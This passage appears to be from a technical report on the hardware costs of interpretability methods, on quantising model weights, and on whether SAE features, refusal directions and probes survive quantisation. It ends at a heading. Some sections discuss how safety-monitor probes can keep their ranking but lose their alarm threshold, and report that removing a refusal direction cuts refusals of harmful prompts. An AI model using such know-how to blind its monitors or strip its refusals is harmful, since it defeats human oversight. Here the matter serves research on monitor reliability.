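A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features, trained on a model with a hidden size of 8,192, has 16 features for each number in the activation and 2.15 billion parameters in total. Training it at 32-bit precision takes 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient, and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights. That comes to 34.4 GB. A batch of 4,096 activations adds about 2 GB of feature values, so the SAE just fits on a 40 GB GPU. Using an SAE that someone else has trained and published takes much less memory, 8.6 GB at 32 bits or half that at 16 bits.

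The time it takes to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) varies with its size and the amount of data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports training times of under an hour on one A40 GPU for 5 to 50 million activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours to train one SAE on a language model using a 40 GB A100.

### Storing activations or generating them again

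An SAE also needs far more activations than any of the earlier methods. A billion tokens from one layer of the 80-layer model take 1 billion × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 16.4 TB, while the text itself takes only a few gigabytes. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs, reports that each 2-byte token becomes 8 KB of activations in a single layer, a 4,096-fold increase.

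*Llama Scope* avoided storing activations. The model fills a buffer with them, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on half, and the model refills the buffer. This needs almost no disk space, but the model and the SAE have to be in GPU memory during the same run, and training another SAE later requires running the model on all the text again.

Google DeepMind stored activations on disk instead of regenerating them when it trained Gemma Scope, its collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. At 32 bits per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TB. The whole project used about 20 petabytes (20,000 TB) of storage and more than 20%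 of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Disk speed was also a problem, because training one SAE at full speed meant reading more than a gigabyte per second. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes for the next version, which covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters.

Smaller groups may be able to get by with much less storage. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B for up to 1.28 billion tokens, whose activations would normally take up 10.5 TB. They varied how many of the activations were distinct and how many were repeats. Quality rose quickly with more distinct activations, then levelled off. An SAE with 16,000 features needed only 20 million distinct activations (164 GB), replayed 64 times, to come close to the best result. One with 128,000 features needed 160 million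 (1.3 TB), replayed eight times.

An SAE trained by replaying stored activations can't learn a feature that never occurs in them. If a feature occurs once in every 10 million tokens on average, a random sample of 20 million tokens misses it about 14% of the time, and a sample of 160 million almost never does. Koriagin and colleagues judged quality mainly by how well the SAE reconstructed activations, which is weak evidence of whether it learned rare features. The smaller sample is a risk for researchers studying such features, for example a model's response to an unusual trigger.

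### Circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one layer, but not how the model gets from one layer to the next. A transcoder is a similar network that takes an MLP's input, turns it into a few active features, and predicts the MLP's output from them. Circuit tracing replaces all the MLPs with transcoders and calculates how strongly each feature influences later ones, which produces an attribution graph. For the Birmingham prompt, the graph might show a feature for Alabama between Birmingham and Montgomery.

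With one transcoder per layer, the computing resources needed grow in proportion to the number of layers, since each transcoder is about as large as an SAE. This already takes substantial hardware; *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 H200 GPUs to train transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The graphs also tend to be cluttered, because similar features appear in several layers and each copy becomes a separate node.

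Cross-layer transcoders reduce this repetition. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, so one feature can do the work of several copies. However, it needs a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. In a model with 80 layers, features in the first layer need decoders for 79 later layers, those in the second need 78, and so on, which adds up to 80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160 decoders. There are also 80 encoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give the general formula:

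parameters = (L × (L − 1) ÷ 2 + L) × e × d²

Here L is the number of layers, d the hidden size, and e the number of features for each number in the activation. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters. With 16 features per number, a cross-layer transcoder for the 80-layer model would need 3.5 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as the model itself. Separate transcoders for each layer would need 172 billion. The formula leaves out decoders from a layer to itself, which some designs include, but for 80 layers they would add only 2.5%.

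Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters. By their formula, the transcoder has about 18 billion parameters. Training took 17.5 hours on eight H100s, with the features divided among the GPUs. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, though storing them at 8 bits introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. As far as the team knows, their software is the first open-source code to train a cross-layer transcoder for a model of that size.

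Other researchers have covered fewer layers or models. For *Chessformer* (2026), researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on only two layers of a chess-playing model, partly for lack of computing power. Google DeepMind's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists SAEs for every Gemma 3 size up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

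### Costs for three sizes of model

Apart from the weights, the memory and disk space that these methods need depend on the number of layers and the hidden size. A model with more parameters does not necessarily have more layers or a larger hidden size. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but only 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, both smaller than in Llama 3.1 70B, because most of its parameters are in its many experts. Only 32 billion parameters are active at a time, so a forward pass takes less than half as much computation. Patching every location in a 200-token prompt would therefore take less computation on Kimi K2 than on Llama 3.1 70B, but the researcher would need room for 2 TB of weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of the model.

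The table compares these two models with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. The weights are at 16 bits, while the SAEs and transcoders train at 32 bits and have 16 features for each number in the activation. Training them at 16 bits, as Draye and colleagues did, would halve their memory. The figures for attribution patching cover only the MLPs' intermediate results, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

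| Method | Passes | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Kimi K2 (1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | none | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Reading all layers, 1,500 tokens | 1 forward | 0.4 GB | 2.0 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Probe on one layer, 1,000 prompts | 1,000 forward | 8 MB | 16 MB | 14 MB |
| Steering vector, 200 prompts | 200 forward, plus test answers | 8 KB | 16 KB | 14 KB |
| Activation patching, every layer and position, 200 tokens | one forward per location | 6,400 passes | 16,000 passes | 12,200 passes |
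| Attribution patching, 200 tokens | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.6 GB | 2.8 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Training an SAE on one layer | depends on the data | 9 GB | 34 GB | 26 GB |
| Storing 1 billion tokens from one layer | 1 forward per text | 8 TB | 16 TB | 14 TB |
| Training a cross-layer transcoder | depends on the data | 2.3 TB | 56 TB | 25 TB |

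## How quantisation shrinks a model, and which versions are published

Probing, steering and patching need little memory beyond the weights, so storing the weights in fewer bits is the most direct way to fit a model onto a smaller machine. This makes the weights less precise, because each is rounded to one of a small number of values.

### Rounding four weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. For example, a model might contain the four weights 0.50, −0.31, 0.08 and 0.02. With 4 bits, the software can use the whole numbers from −7 to 7 as codes. It divides the largest weight, ignoring signs, by 7 to get the step, 0.50 ÷ 7 = 0.0714. It then divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to a whole number, so −0.31 becomes −4.34 and then −4. The file contains the four codes and one copy of the step. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by the step to get a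 usable weight back, so −4 becomes −0.286.

With 8 bits, the codes run from −127 to 127, and the step is 0.50 ÷ 127 = 0.0039.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Weight after 4-bit rounding | 8-bit code | Weight after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 | 0.500 | 127 | 0.500 |
| −0.31 | −4 | −0.286 | −79 | −0.311 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.071 | 20 | 0.079 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.000 | 5 | 0.020 |

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.036 at 4 bits and 0.002 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the smallest weight, 0.02, therefore becomes zero. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant that spreads the codes between the lowest and highest weights, so that none are used for values below −0.31. In this example it reduces the step to 0.054, but the smallest weight still becomes zero.

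MXFP4 spaces its values closely near zero, where most weights are, and more widely far from it. Apart from the sign, a weight can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the scale of its block. With a scale of 1/8, the four weights become 0.50, −0.25, 0.0625 and 0.

The effect of a rounding error depends on the activation that the weight multiplies. If all four activations are 1, the exact weights give a total of 0.29 and the 4-bit weights give 0.286, because the errors nearly cancel. If the activation for the last weight is 10, the exact total rises to 0.47, but the 4-bit total is still 0.286 because that weight was rounded to 0.

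### Smaller groups, AWQ and GPTQ

One improvement is to give each small group of weights its own step. If 0.02 were in a group whose largest weight was 0.05, the step would be 0.0071 and the weight would be kept as 0.021. However, the steps also take up space. Four 4-bit weights that share one 16-bit step take 8 bits each once the step is counted, so practical formats use larger groups. *QATFactory* (2026), which presents software for low-bit training, describes the Q4_K format, which arranges weights in blocks of 256, divided into eight sub-blocks of 32, each with its own scale and offset.

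AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) reduces the effect of rounding error on the weights that multiply large activations. The software runs sample text through the model to find which activations tend to be large, multiplies the matching weights by a factor before rounding, and divides the activations by the same factor to compensate. In the example with an activation of 10, it could multiply the 0.02 weight by 4. The weight becomes 0.08, which rounds to 0.071, the activation becomes 2.5, and the total comes to 0.464 instead of 0.286. The largest weight in the group is still 0.50, so the step doesn't change.

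GPTQ also uses sample text, but it corrects errors after they occur. Xiao and colleagues explain that it rounds a table of weights one column at a time, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. Suppose that weights of 0.02 and 0.10 multiply activations that are nearly always equal, so only their sum, 0.12, matters. With a step of 0.0714, plain rounding turns them into 0 and 0.071. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds the missing 0.02 to the second to get 0.12, and rounds that to 0.143. The error in the sum falls from 0.049 to 0.023.

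The usual sample for GPTQ is 128 texts of 2,048 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. Neither method trains the model further. Both fit their rounding to the sample, so a researcher who studies a rare language, for example, has reason to check what text the maker of a file used.

### Files with mixed numbers of bits

Below 4 bits, accuracy falls quickly. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 16-bit model scored 66.5%. Quantised with GPTQ, it scored 56.3% at 3 bits and 26.8% at 2 bits, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

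One quantisation method keeps a small share of the weights, usually about 0.35%, at 16 bits. It chooses them by multiplying the gradient by the change that rounding would cause and by the size of the weight, which is nearly the same estimate as attribution patching, applied to weights. At an average of 2.1 bits, the model scored 49.2% on MMLU and solved 36% of a set of school maths problems. On the same problems, GPTQ at 2 bits solved 3% and the 16-bit model solved 73%.

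Makers of community files more often vary the number of bits from layer to layer. According to the notes to *Ornith 1.5 35B A3B PrismaQuant AQUA 25GB vllm*, a community version of a small mixture-of-experts model, GPTQ and similar methods round well in a given format, and a separate program chooses the format for each layer. Unsloth, a company that makes many such files, calls this approach "dynamic quantisation". Han and Han, in *Deploying quantized models on Amazon SageMaker AI with Unsloth*, present it as a way to save memory while losing less accuracy.

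Volunteers publish files with 2 to 4 bits per weight for almost every popular model, usually in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on laptops and desktop computers. They use even fewer bits for the largest models. *Kimi K3 GGUF* stores K3's experts, which make up 92.7% of the weight data, in a format of between 1 and 2 bits and the other layers in 4 or 8. One version also deletes 64 of the 896 experts in each layer, so it is no longer the same model. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* mixes 2-, 3- and 4-bit experts to run K3 on one node of eight H200s. According to its notes, rounding loss is about ten times as high at 2 bits as at 4, and 12% of the values are too large for the 2-bit range and are clipped to fit.

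### Training a model to work in 4 bits

Unlike these methods, which all compress a finished model, quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding. The software keeps a precise copy of each weight. For every batch of text, it rounds the precise copies, runs the model with the rounded weights, measures the error in the output, and uses the gradient to adjust the precise copies.

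Rounding has no useful gradient. If the master copy of a weight moves from 0.020 to 0.021, the rounded weight stays at 0 and the output does not change. The exact gradient is therefore zero, and training would stop. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding during the backward pass and applies the gradient as if the model had used the master copy. If each adjustment adds 0.001, a master copy that starts at 0.020 passes 0.0357 after 16 adjustments, and the rounded weight jumps from 0 to 0.071. *AllotNet* (2026), which trains a small model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, uses this method for both weights and activations.

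Moonshot used quantisation-aware training for Kimi K3. According to the model card, this began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns from example answers. Users on Hugging Face have quoted more detail from Moonshot's technical report. The training also covered reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. The model generated its practice answers in the same low-bit format it was trained in. Only the expert weights are in MXFP4, while the attention layers, routers and shared experts have higher precision.

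The earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had 4-bit weights from quantisation-aware training. According to *QAT* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, this doubled its text generation speed.

Pre-training has also begun to move to 4 bits. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* still described this as research. By October, the company had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with results close to those of an 8-bit run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June 2026. NVIDIA (2026) used NVFP4 for the weights, activations and gradients of most of the model's layers during pre-training and kept the more sensitive layers in BF16 or MXFP8.

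### Which versions developers publish

Until 2025, developers of large open-weight models typically published 16-bit or 8-bit weights, and others made the smaller versions. Several developers now publish 4-bit weights themselves, and some publish no higher-precision version.

| Model | Published | Formats from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | MXFP4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4-bit integers |
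| Kimi K2.6 | by June 2026 | 4-bit integers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | BF16, NVFP4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | MXFP4 |
| Qwen3.8 | by August 2026 | BF16, 8-bit |
| Ergo | December 2026 | MXFP4 (default), MXFP8, BF16 |

Moonshot seems to have released no 16-bit version of K3. Neither the model card nor the company's announcement mentions one, and users have asked for it on Hugging Face. K3 probably did exist in 16 bits, though some have concluded otherwise, because the quantisation-aware training began only after pre-training, and the method normally needs a more precise master copy anyway. That copy would not necessarily be better than the released model, because Moonshot adjusted K3 throughout post-training so that the rounded weights, which its customers use, would work.

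The format has confused even knowledgeable users. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the weights, a user who had written a hardware guide maintained that the files were in BF16 and that quantising them to 4 bits would make the model fit on eight H100s. Another user pointed out that eight H100s hold 640 GB, while the files came to about 1.54 TB because they were already at 4 bits. Quantising K3 to 4 bits therefore changes the format without making the files smaller.

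Researchers can run the same experiment on the 16-bit and 4-bit weights of Ergo and Nemotron 3 Ultra and compare the results. They cannot do this with K3, which has no 16-bit version. A developer may release 16-bit weights without having trained the model entirely at 16 bits, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron. NVIDIA later made the 4-bit version from the BF16 weights, choosing a format for each layer according to how sensitive it was. The resulting file averages about 5 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for pure NVFP4.

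### Which chips calculate in 4 bits

Any GPU with enough memory can store 4-bit weights, but only recent ones can multiply them directly. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, supports both MXFP4 and NVFP4. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia claims NVFP4 calculations run four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and up to six times as fast on the GB300. AMD's MI350 and MI355 support MXFP4. An H100 can't do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the software has to expand the weights to a longer format just before using them. The model still takes up less memory, but the calculation is no faster than with 16-bit weights.

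Chip makers therefore convert models to the formats that suit their hardware. NVIDIA publishes an NVFP4 version of K3 for the B200 and B300. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, for the MI350 and MI355, has 4-bit shared experts and 8-bit attention layers, which Moonshot had left at higher precision. For models that exist only in NVFP4, AMD has added a step to SGLang that converts the weights to MXFP4 as they load. It converts one layer at a time because expanding a whole frontier model to BF16 first would take hundreds of gigabytes of extra space.

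Converting a model from one 4-bit format to another rounds its weights a second time. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* (2026) reports that converting Moonshot's 4-bit integers to MXFP4 with plain round-to-nearest, and also rounding activations to 4 bits, lowered the model's MMLU score from 89.62% to 89.05%. The loss is small, but two people who study "Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits" may be working with different weights.

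### Gradients through low-bit weights

Methods that need only forward passes work with low-bit weights as long as the software gives the researcher access to the activations. Attribution patching can also work with low-bit weights, because its backward pass only needs gradients for the activations. Where a layer multiplies activations by weights, the backward pass multiplies gradients by the same weights, which can be expanded from 4-bit values. Fine-tuning requires tiny changes to the weights, which 4-bit codes can't represent, so people who fine-tune a 4-bit model usually freeze its weights and train a small set of additional 16-bit weights, a method called QLoRA.

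Rounded activations cause more trouble because the exact gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. K3 is meant to run with its activations rounded to MXFP8, so an attribution-patching run that used the exact gradient would measure no effect from anything that reaches the output through the calculations in the affected layers. A researcher can use the straight-through estimator here too, or leave the activations unrounded, though the unrounded model differs slightly from the one Moonshot serves.

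Software is often the obstacle to running a backward pass on a quantised model. Inference servers multiply low-bit weights with routines written for speed on a particular chip, and these routines generally calculate only the forward pass. A backward pass that works in 4 bits throughout is hard to write, partly because of how the formats group weights. It uses the same table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, so a block that shared a scale along a row now lies across the direction in which the chip multiplies. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) proposes blocks that work in both directions and reports using them to train models with up to 30 billion parameters. The training emulated the format in software, so it doesn't yet give researchers a fast 4-bit backward pass on existing chips.

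### Expanding the weights to 16 bits

The simplest way to get a working backward pass is to convert the weights back to BF16 and use ordinary PyTorch. For K3, this raises the memory needed for the weights from about 1,560 GB to 5,600 GB. BF16 can represent every MXFP4 value exactly, so the conversion adds no error, but it does not restore the precision lost in quantisation. In the four-weight example, the expanded file would still contain 0.0000 where the original model had 0.02.

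Researchers can avoid most of the additional memory by expanding one layer at a time and discarding it after use. A layer of K3 takes about 60 GB at 16 bits, or 7.5 GB on each of eight GPUs. This method works for forward passes alone, but when a backward pass will follow, PyTorch by default keeps the expanded weights it will need. If the prompts use most of the experts, memory use climbs back towards 5,600 GB during the forward pass. To prevent this, the researcher has to make the software discard each layer's expanded weights and expand them again when the backward pass reaches that layer, which takes more time but little more memory.

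## Whether interpretability findings survive quantisation

A researcher who finds a refusal direction in the activations of a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B has learned something about that copy. Whether this is enough depends on which model they want to understand. They may want to understand the 16-bit model that Meta trained, and use the copy as a stand-in that fits on their GPU. They may be interested in the copy itself, for instance because many people have downloaded it. Or they may want to understand the model that a hosting company serves, which is often quantised too, but not necessarily in the same way.

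People also apply tools built on the original model to its quantised copies. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers fit probes and steering vectors to full-precision weights and whoever deploys the model applies them to quantised ones. Both uses depend on how closely a quantised copy's internals resemble the original's. The resemblance doesn't matter to someone who fits a probe to the quantised model and makes claims only about that model.

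### SAE features after rounding

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested how well sparse autoencoder (SAE) features survive quantisation in Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with over 2 billion. For each model, Duan ran the same text through a 16-bit version and copies with rounded weights, passed the activations through the same published SAE, and compared how strongly each feature responded to each token. Because the SAE was unchanged, any difference came from the rounding. The Gemma SAE came from Gemma Scope, had 16,384 features and took its input from the residual stream at layer 12.

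The comparison uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two series of numbers rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 10, 0 and 4 on five tokens in the original model and 0, 1, 8, 0 and 0 in the copy. It still responds strongly to the third token, but it now responds faintly to the second and not at all to the fifth. The correlation is 0.895. Duan counted a feature as surviving above 0.9, as degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged below 0.5, so this one would narrowly count as degraded. The counts cover only features that respond to more than one token in a thousand, about 7,100 in Gemma.

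The table also gives the change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: features damaged | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
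| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded. When Duan repeated the perplexity test with longer texts, the 6-bit copy also had better perplexity than the original, although only about half of its features survived. Someone who chose a format by perplexity alone could pick one of these copies and assume that its features were intact.

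The perplexity figures may be unreliable. Gemma's perplexity at 16 bits was 459 in the main test and 46 in the test with longer text. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 7.9 for Qwen3-4B, a somewhat larger model, on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. A gap that large suggests a problem in the Gemma set-up, perhaps a missing start-of-text marker, which Gemma models expect. Rounding that improves a model in that state may not improve one that works normally. The feature counts come from the same pipeline as the figure of 459, so any such problem may have affected them too.

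The 4-bit row probably overstates the damage done by common 4-bit methods. Duan rounded to the nearest value with one step for each row of a weight matrix, which in Gemma-2-2B can contain 9,216 weights. A single large weight then sets the step for thousands of small ones. MXFP4 has a separate scale for every 32 weights, and GPTQ and AWQ take further measures to limit the error. The 46% rise in perplexity is a sign of a badly damaged model. The counts also depend on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive at a threshold of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. The steady decline in surviving features from 8 bits down is better established than any single percentage in the table.

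Features with a strong signal survived best. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest value in the original model and found that 92% of the top quarter survived in the 6-bit copy, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. This is probably because rounding disturbs all activations to some extent, and weak features are easier to obscure. Researchers can easily check which features are most at risk before they quantise anything by calculating each feature's highest value.

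### The same SAE on a pruned model

Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, seems to affect largely the same features. Duan deleted the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features that failed to survive at least one of the two methods, 79% failed to survive both.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, reached a more encouraging conclusion after deleting far more, half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used WANDA, which removes weights that are small and multiply small activations, then compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model. For the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variation in the pruned model's activations and the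 new one 88.3%. For the MLP output the gap was larger, 63.1% against 75.0%. They also tested whether changing SAE features could alter one fact about a city or person, such as a city's country, without changing others. On the MLP output, the original SAE did better in this test than the new one.

The two studies used the same layer of the same model and SAEs from the same collection, but Gupte and colleagues measured how well the SAE works as a whole, while Duan measured whether individual features still respond to the same tokens. An SAE can reproduce a pruned model's activations well with a somewhat different mix of features from the one it used before pruning. A researcher who wants a usable breakdown of a compressed model's activations can probably start from the existing SAE. Someone who relies on another person's label for a feature of the 16-bit model should check that feature on the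 compressed copy. Gupte and colleagues left quantisation to future work.

Neither study shows that the compressed model has lost the information. When a frozen SAE stops detecting a feature, the model may still represent it in a slightly different direction. Training a new SAE on the compressed model would help distinguish lost information from a changed direction, but would take the resources described earlier.

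### How similar two directions have to be

Steering vectors and probes depend on directions in activation space. Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Varshney argues that a cosine alone is not evidence, because two estimates of the same direction in the same model also differ by chance.

Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction, like other steering vectors, from the average activations of n harmful and n harmless prompts. A different set of prompts would give slightly different averages and a slightly different direction. The typical cosine between two such estimates, each from half of the prompts, is the noise floor:

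noise floor ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n × ρ² ÷ d

Here d is the hidden size, and the separation ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by how much prompts of the same class typically differ in a single dimension.

To derive the formula, let δ be the true distance between the classes and σ the spread within a class. An average over n/2 prompts has an error with variance 2σ²/n in each dimension, and subtracting one average from another doubles this to 4σ²/n. Over all d dimensions, the error adds 4dσ²/n to the squared length of each estimated direction, making it δ² + 4dσ²/n on average. The errors of the two estimates are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product of the two directions, leaving δ². Dividing δ² by δ² + 4dσ²/n gives the formula.

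Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has a hidden size of 1,536, and found values between 33 and 61 depending on the layer. With 89 prompts per class and ρ at 61, κ is about 218 and the noise floor is 0.982. With ten prompts per class, the floor would be about 0.86, and two measurements of the same model would seem to disagree.

Varshney then compared the refusal direction at 16 bits with the direction in simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies, estimating each from the same 89 prompts per class. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree, and Varshney reports "no detected movement". At 4 bits it was 0.9647, or about 15 degrees. Rounding can make the estimate noisier without rotating the direction, so Varshney measured the noise floor again inside the 4-bit model by splitting its prompts at random 200 times. The average cosine was 0.9803, with a standard deviation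 of 0.0052. The measured cosine is three standard deviations lower, which means the direction did rotate.

This comparison is conservative and could miss a small rotation. The 16-bit and 4-bit directions come from the same prompts and share much of their sampling error, so without any rotation their cosine should be higher than the floor.

A detectable rotation may not matter in practice. With a cosine of 0.9647, a steering vector from the 16-bit model still has more than 96% of its length along the direction that the 4-bit model uses. Varshney tested whether it steers the 4-bit model equally well, using 45,000 generated answers. The detailed results are withheld because the answers were labelled by a simple search for refusal phrases, and nobody had checked those labels against human judgement. Varshney reports only two effects, considering them too large for labelling errors to explain.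 Removing the refusal direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful prompts at every precision tested. Adding the direction in proportion to the size of the activations pushed refusals of harmless prompts close to the maximum at the lowest strength. At four times that strength, refusals fell to exactly zero at every precision, possibly because the model no longer produced sensible text. Neither effect shows whether steering works as well at 4 bits as at 16.

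The noise floor affects how to interpret earlier claims. Chhabra and Khalili reported in 2025 that quantisation barely changes the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B, with a cosine of 0.996, but did not say how many prompts they used. Varshney extrapolated the noise floor to that model in two ways. With 100 prompts per class, the two estimates would be 0.958 and 0.984, well below the reported value. With 1,024 prompts, they would be 0.9958 and 0.9984, so 0.996 would be no better than the agreement between two random halves of the prompts.

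### How a probe can keep its ranking and lose its threshold

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a probe used as a monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a fixed threshold.

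Suppose a probe scores three harmless prompts 0, 1 and 2 and three harmful ones 4, 5 and 6, and flags any score above 3. Its AUROC is 1 and all six decisions are correct. If quantisation adds 4 to every score, the harmless prompts get 4, 5 and 6 and the harmful ones 8, 9 and 10. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags every prompt, so half its decisions are wrong. Raising the threshold to 7 makes all six correct again.

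Rounding can easily cause a shift like this. In the earlier example of four weights, it turned 0.02 into 0. If that weight multiplies an activation that is close to 10 on every prompt, the total that a probe reads will be about 0.2 lower on every prompt in the rounded model.

The signal can also get weaker compared with the noise, so harmful and harmless scores overlap more and a new threshold helps much less. Varshney simulated both problems with artificial data. A large shift left the AUROC at 0.804 while accuracy fell from 74% to 55%, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Shrinking the signal to 30% of its original strength lowered the AUROC to 0.670, and a new threshold recovered only 37%. The simulation shows that both problems are possible, but not how often quantisation causes them.

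A researcher can tell a pure shift in scores from a loss of signal by plotting the quantised model's scores against the 16-bit model's. After a pure shift, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1 that does not pass through the origin, whereas a loss of signal scatters them around a line with a lower slope.

### Evidence that probes and neurons stay stable

Real quantisation has so far done little harm to probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the residual stream at six layers of 16-bit Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes learned to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan then tested the frozen probes on copies of the models quantised in five formats, including 8-bit, GPTQ, AWQ and NF4, the 4-bit format that QLoRA uses.

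Across 840 combinations of model, format, probe, layer and training sample, the median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation. The loss exceeded 0.05 in 16 combinations, and no probe fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. Fine-tuning did much more harm. After ordinary fine-tuning with small adapters, 43% of the probes lost more than 0.05, and after QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model already quantised to 4 bits, 54% did.

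The 840 cases come from only seven quantised models, five of them versions of the same Qwen model, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests. Each model accounts for 120 cases, from four probes, six layers and five training samples. AUROC also stays the same if all the scores shift by the same amount. The study therefore shows that quantised models keep the information these probes read, but not whether an alarm threshold set on the 16-bit model still works.

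Duan found most SAE features gone at 4 bits in one study, but probes nearly unchanged in another. Part of the difference is that the rounding was much cruder in the SAE study. The probes also had an easier task. A probe for harmful requests detects a large distinction by combining all 2,304 numbers in Gemma's residual stream, and many of the rounding errors cancel. An SAE feature often represents something narrow with a weak signal, and Duan's test required it to follow the original closely from token to token. Findings about broad properties should therefore survive quantisation better than findings about individual features.

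*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examines individual neurons in six models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, at 8 and 4 bits. The share of dead neurons, which stay near zero on all the test data, barely changed. In the first layer of Meta's older OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad also counted salient neurons, the ones that contribute most to an answer, in the first, middle and last layers. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the total fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B but rose from 966 to 1,104 in Microsoft's Phi-2. Accuracy usually dropped by 1 to 4 points.

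Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantisation causes no drastic change, which is fair for most of their measurements, but there are exceptions. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, the number of salient neurons fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits. Llama 2 7B lost 14 points at recognising toxic comments at 4 bits, and Phi-2 lost 17 points on film reviews even at 8 bits. Counting salient neurons also can't show whether they are the same ones before and after quantisation, because half of them could be replaced by others without changing the total.

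### Circuits at 4 bits and at 2 bits

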